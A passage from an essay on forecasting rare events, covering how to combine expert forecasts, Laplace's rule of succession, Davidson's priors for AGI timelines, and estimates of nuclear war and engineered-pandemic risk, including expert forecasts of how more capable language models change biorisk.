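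Ord's argument from disagreement works only if the experts are about equally likely to be right. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject shouldn't get the same weight as one who has studied it. But job titles are a poor guide to who deserves more weight here. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* found that superforecasters and subject experts were similarly accurate on *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise both groups' capability forecasts rather than to prefer one group.

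A forecast also deserves less weight if its reasons are out of date. Someone who argued in 2025 that AI would not complete day-long software tasks before 2030 needs a new argument. The weight should also depend on the forecaster's incentives. Anthropic's employees know more than the public about current models, but they also chose to work on AI and gain if it succeeds. Their forecasts of AI's capabilities deserve more weight than their forecasts of how quickly other industries will adopt AI, because they have less special knowledge about adoption.

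Surveys can also miss people with unusual views. Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters in the economists' study, notes in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that only 30 of the 2,209 AI industry professionals on the researchers' list took part. Those who expect the largest effects may have been too busy building AI to spend eight hours on a survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which changed little, but this cannot correct for differences in beliefs about AI between those who took part and those who didn't.

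Even a large group of experts may provide little independent evidence. If 50 economists all expect slow adoption because electricity spread slowly, their agreement adds little to the argument any one of them could make. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have led respondents to rely too heavily on the past.

The superforecaster behind Bayesian Investor is an extreme example of how much forecasters disagree. In a related LEAP survey, they gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%, and forecast economic growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Growth at that rate would make the economy about 260 times as large in 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%, the superforecasters' median for the late 2040s.

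The 32% forecast rests on much the same argument as Erdil and Besiroglu's, that capable AI would act like rapid population growth. Bayesian Investor is reluctant to defer to the other participants, and is fairly confident that they saw nothing important that was left out of this forecast. If the others did overlook the population argument, the 32% forecast deserves more weight than one answer among 38. But they may have considered the argument and found it unconvincing, and many forecasters could say that others had overlooked their own favourite argument.

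The group's median would still be 2.5% if the 32% were changed to 3%, so it doesn't reflect this dissent at all. Averaging therefore loses information, and how much depends on the method.

### Averages, mixtures and log odds

Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2% and another expects 6%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Averaging their percentiles gives a distribution centred on 4%, with an 80% interval from 2.7% to 5.3%, which excludes both forecasters' best guesses.

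An equal mixture produces each growth rate by picking one of the two forecasters at random, then drawing from that person's distribution. It keeps both forecasters' peaks, near 2% and 6%, with a dip at 4%, and its 80% interval runs from 1.2% to 6.8%. For forecasts of when AI could do almost all remote jobs, Ord suggests that a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's is a reasonable choice for readers.

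Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts both ways. For their main results they took the median of each percentile, which gives economists an 80% interval of 1.0% to 4.0% for growth. The mixture of the economists' forecasts gives 0.7% to 4.6%. For AI experts, the two methods differ more in the upper tail. The median of their 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario was 6.5%, but the 90th percentile of their mixture was 10%, the highest value the researchers allowed.

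They prefer the medians for accuracy and cite research showing that a mixture of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. The mixture tends to be too wide because it adds the disagreement between forecasters to uncertainty that each has already stated correctly. If the forecasters are overconfident, as the respondents to Carlini's survey were, the extra width helps offset this. A mixture is therefore a better choice for AI in 2030 than for next year's growth, where forecasters have long records and many chances to correct their errors.

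For a yes/no event, each forecaster gives only one probability. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which is what a mixture does. The main alternative is to average the log odds and convert the result back. If p is a probability, then

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Three forecasts | Median | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7%, 10%, 20% | 10% | 12.2% | 11.2% |
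| 1%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The forecasts in the top row are the economists' quartiles for rapid progress, and the methods give nearly the same result. The results differ a lot when forecasts are far apart or close to zero, as forecasts of catastrophe often are. In the bottom row, averaging the probabilities gives a result more than seven times as high as averaging the log odds.

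Averaging log odds gives the most certain forecaster great influence. If the lowest forecast in the bottom row fell from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the result would drop from 0.5% to 0.1%, while the average of probabilities would stay at 3.7%. A forecast of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the others thought. This is a serious weakness, because few people have evidence that can distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million for an event without precedent.

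Averaging probabilities also limits how badly the combined forecast can score. With three forecasters, the average gives the actual outcome at least a third of the probability that the best forecaster gave it, so its logarithmic penalty can exceed the best forecaster's by at most ln 3, or about 1.1. But one careless forecast of 50% adds almost 17 percentage points to the average, even if the other two forecasters have excellent reasons for saying 1%.

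Both methods give the wrong answer when forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, then each learns something different and moves to 30%. Either average gives 30%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 3.9, so someone who knew both would reach about 62%. If the two had read the same report, 30% would be right. People forecasting AI share much of their evidence, including METR's results and the history of electricity, so their combined forecast should stay much closer to the average.

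A sensible default for transformation and catastrophe is to average the experts' probabilities, after removing forecasts that concern a different event or rely on outdated evidence. The individual forecasts should appear next to the average, because an average of 20% could mean that everyone says 20%, or that some say 1% and others 50%. If the group is divided, new evidence about the source of the disagreement could move the average a long way.

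### From capable AI to widespread use

Economic transformation needs both capable AI and wide adoption, so combining experts' forecasts of only one of these doesn't give the probability of transformation. Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it takes less than 10.

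If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 followed by diffusion in under three years is

0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%

so about 6% by the end of 2030 along this path. Slightly later AGI could also spread in time if diffusion were faster still. Filling in Alexander's numbers with straight lines gives an 11% chance that AGI arrives in 2028, 2029 or 2030, and on average about a 12% chance that it then spreads before the end of 2030. This adds 1.3 percentage points, for a total between 7% and 8%.

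The two stages are probably not independent. Alexander points out that AGI could do the work of its own adoption, such as setting up software, handling security and training employees. If AGI arrives by 2027, progress may also be unusually fast, so AI would soon get better at this work. If early AGI raised the chance of diffusion within three years to 50%, the path would have a 12.5% chance. But early arrival could instead slow diffusion, because regulators and firms would have had less time to prepare. If the chance of diffusion fell to 10%, the path's chance would be 2.5%.

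Alexander argues for a longer gap mostly because of regulation. Regulation delayed Waymo's driverless cars by about five years, and personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the PC on nearly every measure, so he chose a median of 10 years.

AI could become far more capable before it is widely used. Alexander's median estimate is four years from AGI to AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, which is much shorter than his median diffusion gap. A low probability of economic transformation by 2030 therefore doesn't imply an equally low probability of very dangerous AI.

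Alexander's threshold for diffusion is close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Cognitive workers make up about 62% of US employees, so if AI did half of their jobs, it would do about 31% of all work, compared with 30% in that scenario. The median economist's forecasts imply a chance of about 1% or less that growth reaches the scenario's level, while Alexander's imply a 7% or 8% chance of the scenario's level of automation. If we treat 1% and 7% as forecasts of the same outcome, averaging the probabilities gives 4% and averaging the log odds gives 2.7%.

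Both figures are rough, since automation on that scale might not produce the expected growth by 2030. Alexander is more optimistic than the economists about both AI and its adoption, so a forecaster who trusts him on the first and them on the second would arrive at a probability between theirs. Alexander's estimate of the diffusion gap implies only a 25% chance of widespread use by 2030, even if AGI is certain to arrive by the end of 2027.

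## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No technology has yet taken over half of an economy's cognitive work within a few years, so experts who forecast this have no past cases to count. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. For example, to estimate the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year, they might look up what share of the city's earlier new restaurants closed that soon. Those earlier restaurants are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. A different reference class, such as new pizzerias, would probably give a different base rate.

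Simple counting fails when an event has never happened. Suppose a small dam has stood for eight years without overflowing. Counting gives an estimate of zero for the yearly chance of an overflow, but even if the chance were 5% every year, the dam would still have a 66% chance of getting through eight years without one.

### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to turn such a record into a probability. Treat each year as a trial, and let p be the unknown chance of an overflow in any one year. Laplace's starting assumption, a uniform prior, is that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before anyone has seen any data. The rest takes four steps:

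1. For a given p, the chance of n years without an overflow is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The average of this over all values of p is 1 / (n + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 years without an overflow is 1 / (n + 2).
4. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 2 gives the chance that next year passes safely, given that the first n years did. This is (n + 1) / (n + 2).

The chance of an overflow next year is therefore 1 / (n + 2), or 10% for the dam. The general formula, called the rule of succession, is (s + 1) / (n + 2) for an event that has happened s times in n trials, as if we had seen one extra trial with the event and one without it.

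The same division gives the chance of no event in the next m trials after n trials without one:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For the next four years at the dam, this is 9/13, which leaves a 31% chance of an overflow.

The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It adds half a year with an overflow and half a year without one to the record, instead of one of each, so the chance of an overflow next year is 0.5 / (n + 1), or 5.6%. To find the chance of an overflow over several years, we multiply the yearly chances of no overflow, updating after each safe year, and subtract the result from 1. Over four years, the chance is 18%.

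### Choices that the data do not settle

Other choices besides the prior also change the answer. If the dam replaced an identical one that stood for 32 years and never overflowed either, we could start counting when the old dam opened. We could also use trials longer or shorter than a year.

| Method | Chance of an overflow in the next four years |
|---|---|
| Yearly trials, uniform prior | 31% |
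| Yearly trials, Jeffreys prior | 18% |
| Four-year trials, uniform prior | 25% |
| Monthly trials, uniform prior | 33% |
| Yearly trials, uniform prior, counting from the old dam's opening | 9% |

The length of a trial matters because it changes the prior. With yearly trials, a uniform prior gives a new dam an 80% chance of overflowing in its first four years. With a single four-year trial, it gives 50%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) avoids this dependence on trial length by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. After a period T without an event, its formula gives a chance of T / (T + t) that none will happen in a further period t. For a dam that has gone eight years without overflowing, the chance of no overflow in the next four is 8/12, so the chance of an overflow is 33%.

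These choices matter less when there are more events to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or above from mid-2022 to the end of 2029. Based on three past earthquakes, Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 24% and their own method gave 38%. Based on 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 40% and their method gave 44%. Forecasters of AI-driven transformation have no past events to count, so their estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

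A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule gives any event a 50% chance of happening on the first trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that this means a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, would collapse in its first year. The essay recommends choosing a realistic first-year chance from similar cases. If that chance is 1/F and we otherwise follow Laplace, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials is

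m / (F + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets F to 2. If 1% of similar dams overflow in their first year, F is 100 and our dam's chance of overflowing in the next four years is 4/111, or 3.6%. This estimate is far below any figure in the table and comes mostly from what we know about other dams.

### Davidson's estimate for AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this method to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and whether AGI exists yet.

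By the end of 2020, researchers had worked for 64 years without achieving AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, applied without adjustment, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. Davidson looked at four reference classes to find a better estimate of the chance of success in the first year.

| Reference class | First-year chance of AGI it suggests | How informative Davidson considered it |
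|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300, which gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving by 2036. He called all the arguments for this number fairly weak. A low first-year chance makes the starting date matter less. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43% under Laplace's plain rule, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% under Davidson's version. A low first-year chance also makes past failure weak evidence, because 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

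The 4% treats every year as equally productive. But research can achieve more in a year when more people work on it, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He assumed that effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. Growth in published papers suggested about 11% for AI. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a typical field's year. The 16 years to 2036 then count as about 40 typical years and the previous 64 as about 159, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

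40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

Faster growth also means more failed trials in the past, which is why the estimate only doubles.

In another version, each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system was a trial. Under the most aggressive spending forecast, the 16 years to 2036 would contain more than a third as many trials as the previous 64 years. The central estimate was 15%, partly because Davidson gave weight to starting the count of failures much later.

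Davidson gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of versions that had made earlier AGI more likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

One objection to the simple model is that AGI can't be equally likely in every trial, because researchers build on earlier work. Davidson tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after 50 years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of about two, as long as the number of remaining steps was left unknown. That condition is important because most people arguing about AGI want to know how many steps remain.

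### What has been learned since 2021

Davidson calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which it hadn't. Extending the method to December 2026 puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 1% if trials are counted in calendar years and 2% if they are counted by the amount of work researchers do.

These low figures don't reflect the most important evidence of the past five years, which is that AI systems went from short answers to software tasks that take people many hours. The method counts only whether AGI exists, so a system that narrowly misses the definition is as much of a failure as the programs of 1956. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was, so that readers could add it themselves. A forecaster who uses the 1% or 2% without adding it would be ignoring most of what is now known.

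The inputs have also grown faster than forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of two other models, computing power for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, while Davidson's most aggressive assumption in 2021 works out at about 2.5-fold. The two reviewed models, Cotra's from 2020 and Davidson's from 2023, were close on hardware but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They assumed that better algorithms would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about three times. Correcting the growth rates moves the 2023 model's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. That date still depends on a guess about how much computing power AGI needs, which nobody can check yet.

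Even a well-measured base rate can go out of date. The rate of 1/170 a year for mathematical conjectures came from a period when people did all the work. In July 2026, an AI model resolved a problem that had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026), one of a series of such results. After 86 years without a solution, Laplace's rule would have given that problem about a 1% chance of being resolved in 2026. One such result doesn't refute a 1% forecast, but a series of them suggests that the old rate no longer applies.

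*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (2023) applied the rule to 206 open conjectures and gave a 90% interval of 6 to 16 solutions within three years. The three years ended in January 2026, so the forecast can now be checked, but no count of solutions appears to be public.

### Which history of growth to use

AGI could arrive without transforming the economy, so economic transformation needs its own reference class. One option is earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries use. Each of those two came with roughly one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year. If AI matched them, US growth might rise from 2% to 3%, well short of tripling.

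However, electricity and computers are only two cases, and adding steam power makes the answer less clear. Industrial economies eventually grew several times faster than the farming economies before them, but this took generations and steam was only one cause. For the class of technologies that transformed work and society, Davidson assumes that there have been two such events in history and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress. These assumptions lead to the ceiling of 1/130 a year.

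Growth in the leading economies is another reference class. Davidson notes that US GDP per person has risen steadily for about 150 years, and that forecasters commonly extend this trend. Simply extending it assigns no chance to transformation. If we instead treat those years as 150 trials without a lasting, technology-driven tripling of growth, Laplace's rule gives a 2.6% chance that one will start by the end of 2030.

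Over thousands of years, however, growth has sped up. A hypothetical economy might take 800 years to double, then 400, then 200, then 100. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the growth rate doubles each time. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* cites a projection of the actual long-run record in which the world economy reaches growth of more than 30% a year between 2043 and 2065.

| Reference class | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2065 |
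|---|---|---|
| Electricity and computers | No tripling of growth | No tripling of growth |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 3% chance of another | At most 26% chance of another |
| 150 years of steady US growth, with Laplace's rule | 2.6% chance of a lasting tripling | 21% chance of a lasting tripling |
| Long-run acceleration | Growth still below 30% a year | Growth above 30% a year |

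The reference classes use different thresholds, but their estimates clearly differ much more for 2065 than for 2030. Even the estimate based on past acceleration doesn't put explosive growth before 2043.

Steady US growth over those 150 years is a serious problem for the acceleration view, under which the growth rate should have kept rising. One explanation is that a larger economy used to support more people, whose ideas made it larger still, but this loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI that could replace researchers and other workers might restart the loop. Forecasters should give the long record more weight if they think AI will soon be able to do this, and rely more on the past 150 years if they expect human bottlenecks to last.

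### Is AI too different from anything before?

Some people reject all these reference classes because nothing in the past could do intellectual work by itself. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, discuss the same difficulty with unprecedented catastrophes, where past frequencies can't directly give a probability. They note that a wrong or overconfident number can lead to worse decisions than no number, but they also give the case for using numbers, which is that a rough estimate adds information and people can improve it later.

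AI's novelty is a good reason to distrust any single reference class, but it doesn't support a particular probability. It could make transformation more likely than the past suggests, or it could create obstacles that earlier technologies never faced. Anyone who concludes that transformation is almost impossible or almost certain needs an argument beyond novelty.

A base rate is only a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. Karnofsky started from Davidson's figures of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. After considering expert surveys and estimates of the computing power needed, he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By transformative he meant powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The added evidence barely changed his estimate for 2036, but it multiplied the odds for 2060 by almost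 seven.

The same arithmetic applies to economic transformation by 2030. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. To reach the 7% or 8% that Alexander's forecasts imply, the forecaster needs evidence about four times as likely to appear if transformation is coming by 2030 as if it is not. Rapid gains on long software tasks may be that strong. But most firms still used AI lightly in 2026, which is more likely if transformation is not coming by 2030, so the combined evidence may justify a smaller increase. If the starting figure already allows for the growth of computing power, using that growth to raise the estimate would count the same evidence twice.

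## What nuclear war and engineered pathogens show about rare catastrophes

Nuclear war is a good test of the rule of succession because the run of years without one is long and easy to count. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. As of August 2026, these were still the only wartime uses of nuclear weapons, according to News Central's *Nagasaki Bombing Symbolises Humanity's Destructive Capacity* (2026).

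With 81 years since the last use, the rule gives a chance of 1/83 for the next year.

| Method | Chance of use in the next year | Chance in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| 81 quiet years, uniform prior | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 81 quiet years, Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 82 years including 1945 as a year of use, uniform prior | 2.4% | 9.0% |

The main reason to leave out 1945 is that only one country then had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate. J. Peter Scoblic, who researches nuclear weapons and forecasting at the think tank New America, notes that no country has ever used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear-armed country.

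### From one weapon to mass death

The rule of succession does not account for how bad an event is. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear exchange between such countries. The rule therefore gives a yearly chance of 1/79, or 1.3%, slightly higher than the 1.2% it gives for any use of nuclear weapons. An exchange cannot be more likely than any use, because every exchange involves a use. The error occurs because each calculation starts from its own uniform prior and the exchange has the shorter record.

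A consistent estimate multiplies the probability of the broadest event by the chance of each further step, given the steps before it. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell tournament, did this in October 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine. Its forecasters allowed up to a year for each step. The last column below multiplies the 4.7% from the quiet record by their conditional probabilities.

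| Event | Chance if the previous step happens | Forecast in October 2022 | Starting from 81 quiet years, over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon (in the forecast, Russia in Ukraine) | – | 16% | 4.7% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads further | 9.6% | 1.6% | 0.45% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 23% | 0.36% | 0.10% |

None of these events is a catastrophe if that means killing more than 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people. If half of the wars that reached London killed that many, the chance over four years would be about 0.05%, roughly a ninetieth of the chance of any use. The half is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out wars that would never reach London, such as one between India and Pakistan. Still, people who agree on the facts could put "the risk of nuclear war" at 5% or 0.05%, depending on whether they mean any use or a catastrophe. Even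 the smaller risk is not negligible, because a 0.05% chance of 820 million deaths is an average of 410,000 deaths.

The 16% forecast was about 13 times the 1.2% yearly rate estimated from the record without nuclear use, because the forecasters had specific evidence. Several of Putin's gambles had failed, and he risked losing power if the war dragged on. One forecaster cited a rule of thumb against going below 5% when a decision depends on one person. Against this, using a small nuclear weapon would achieve little along a front of about 1,000 km and would alienate neutral countries such as India. Russia used no nuclear weapon in the following year, but that outcome was only about 1.2 times as likely under a 1.2% forecast as under a 16% forecast.

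The forecasters agreed much less about what would follow a first use. Their estimates of the chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within a year ran from one in 100,000 to 40%. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the log odds of the other five, which gave the 9.6%. Averaging the log odds of all seven would have given 3.5%, and averaging the seven probabilities directly would have given 14.5%. The choice of averaging method can therefore change every later figure in the chain by a factor of about four.

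### Why two estimates for London differed fifteenfold

Samotsvety made its best-known nuclear estimate earlier that year, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters how likely a person in London was to die in a nuclear explosion within the next month. Their combined estimate was 24 in a million, which they considered too low to justify leaving the city. Scoblic published a critique and, with some reluctance, his own numbers.

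| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, an informed person fails to get out first | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, that person dies | 78% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Chance of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

The two sides nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear exchange. Most of the gap came from the next two steps, which depend on whether leaders can stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Strategists have argued about this since the early Cold War. Scoblic pointed out that London contains the kind of command centres Russian doctrine treats as targets. He also quoted General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, as saying that the command's annual exercise always ends in global nuclear war. The exercise is limited evidence,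 though, because its planners may want to practise every stage.

Scoblic thought 50% was a reasonable starting point for a question with so much disagreement and so little data. Samotsvety's forecasters replied that complexity doesn't justify 50%. If a nuclear war could end as an isolated accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or reach London, total ignorance would give each outcome 25%. Scoblic answered that the 25% depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Someone who lists six ways to contain a war and one way to lose control has made containment look likely before considering any evidence. Laplace's rule has the same weakness, because its result depends on the trial length a forecaster chooses.

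They also disagreed about whether the rule applies at all. Scoblic considered nuclear war close to a pure case of Knightian uncertainty, in which there are no past statistics from which to calculate a risk. He quoted the nuclear-weapons expert James Acton, who said he could not estimate even the order of magnitude. Samotsvety's forecasters thought the risk could be estimated and suggested starting with Laplace's rule. One of them had used it in March and then halved the result, reasoning that the rule tends to overestimate.

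Samotsvety had the better argument for stating a number, because a person deciding whether to leave London has to rely on some estimate of the risk, even an unstated one. Scoblic was more convincing about how little confidence to place in those estimates, since nothing in the record can show whether 18% or 65% is closer to the truth. The following month passed without a nuclear exchange, but this couldn't settle the disagreement because both sides had put the chance of no exchange at about 99.9%.

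The starting estimate also depended on how the forecasts were averaged. An earlier analysis by Luisa Rodríguez averaged probabilities and put the chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange at 0.38% a year. In her sample, the superforecasters' estimates were about a tenth of the experts'. Samotsvety's forecasters preferred to average log odds, which gives 0.13% from the same answers, and Scoblic accepted that this would lower his own estimate somewhat.

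### What near misses add

Counting 81 years without nuclear use treats the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the same kind of evidence as a calm year. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists four occasions when the world moved closer to nuclear war: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, Ukraine in 2022, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war over Cuba had been one in three. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

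Four crises in 81 years is about one every 20 years, so a forecaster should expect about 0.2 of a crisis in the next four. The chance of nuclear use then depends on how dangerous each crisis is:

| Chance of nuclear use in each crisis | Chance that all four pass safely | Chance of use in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 2% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.2% |

The four safe outcomes favour a 10% risk per crisis over a 33% risk by a factor of about three, and 1% over 10% by a factor of only 1.5. This evidence is too weak to rule out Kennedy's guess, and weaker still for showing that a crisis is nearly harmless. The result also depends on which events are counted, since including every false alarm would raise the number of near misses and lower the average danger of each.

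Near misses can also be evidence of safety. In 1995 Russian operators detected a research rocket that resembled a missile from a US submarine. President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open, but he waited, and it became clear that the rocket was flying away from Russia. But as a commenter on Scoblic's critique points out, relations with the West were friendly at the time, and a leader who expected an attack might have waited less. If so, false alarms and crises make each other more dangerous, and counting them separately underestimates the risk.

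Samotsvety's forecasters argued that governments have learned from close calls and become better able to de-escalate. Scoblic replied that the hotline they cited, between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963. Historians are still finding out what happened during the Cuban missile crisis, and he doubted that the two leaders with authority to launch had learned the lessons.

### Whether survivors can trust a quiet record

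A war that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. If 1,000 planets each had a 0.1% yearly chance of such a war and another 1,000 each had a 5% chance, about 922 of the safer planets and 16 of the more dangerous ones would still have inhabitants after 81 years. The survivors in both groups would have a history with no such war.

People disagree about what an inhabitant should conclude. One view is that the inhabitant should be about 98% confident of living on a safer planet, because almost all survivors do. The other is that the odds stay at 50–50, because any survivor must have seen a peaceful past, so the record is no evidence of which kind of planet it is.

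Survivorship bias is a serious problem for estimating the chance of extinction, but a small one for most of the events that forecasters ask about. Nearly everyone would survive the use of a single nuclear weapon, so 81 years without one being used is real evidence of how likely that is. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, the other 90% could still record it. Forecasters should use the historical record to estimate the chance of a first use, and other evidence, such as near misses and studies of escalation, to estimate the chance of the very worst outcomes.

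### Attacks, accidents and natural pandemics

Biological events have a fuller record than nuclear war, but natural disease caused nearly all the mass deaths in that record. In 2024 Samotsvety counted four natural pandemics in the previous hundred years that each killed more than a million people in a single year: the 1957–58 influenza, the Hong Kong flu, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. That rate implies a 34% chance of another within ten years. Starting the count in 1918, to include that year's influenza, would raise the figure to 38%.

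Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people, with one possible exception. In 1346 the army besieging Caffa, a port in Crimea, used the bodies of soldiers who had died of plague as weapons. Some writers have speculated that this brought the Black Death to Europe, but plague could have arrived without it. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

Laboratory accidents have had a larger toll. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. Many researchers suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, because the virus closely matched strains from the 1950s. The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute.

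No pandemic has been confirmed to come from an engineered pathogen. Genetic engineering dates only from 1973. Few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause mass death, and states gain little from a weapon that can spread to their own population. An international taboo also discourages bioweapons programmes. Investigators might be unable to prove that an outbreak was engineered, so the lack of confirmed cases is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

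The rule of succession gives a 1.8% chance of an engineered pandemic in the next year, based on the 53 years since 1973 without one. That is almost certainly too high, because the rule starts at 50% when there is no track record, so it would give a new skyscraper a 50% chance of collapse. If the definition is broadened to any large epidemic caused by people, including by accident, counting one disputed outbreak doubles the estimate to 3.6%.

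### How more capable AI changed the experts' forecasts

Specialists who use more than the count alone give lower estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of this in 2028.

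The participants then forecast the same event under 13 assumptions about what language models could do. One was that a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. On that assumption, the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results for the superforecasters. If the annual risk stayed constant, the experts' two forecasts would amount to 1.2% and 5.9% over four years.

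Together, these two forecasts imply that the experts gave such a model at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. Most participants expected it to take until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, so the assumption behind the 0.3% was out of date almost as soon as the experts made the forecast.

The risk now may be lower than 1.5% a year. The experts may have pictured AI that was far more useful to an attacker in every way. AI also passed the test early, which suggests that the test is easier than they thought, and answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. But AI in 2028 will be much stronger than o3, so even 1.5% could be too low.

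In the experts' forecasts, safeguards made almost as much difference as AI capability. When the experts assumed that AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The institute also describes a requirement to keep the most advanced models' weights private. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how many countries and companies will adopt such measures, a political question on which virologists have no special expertise.

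### Five centuries of catastrophes

Both hazards belong to a wider class of events that kill a noticeable share of humanity. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Among these events, those ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare, so he puts the chance of one that kills at least 10% at 0.2% a year. Over four years, the chance is 8% for an event that kills at least 1% and 0.8% for one that kills at least 10%.

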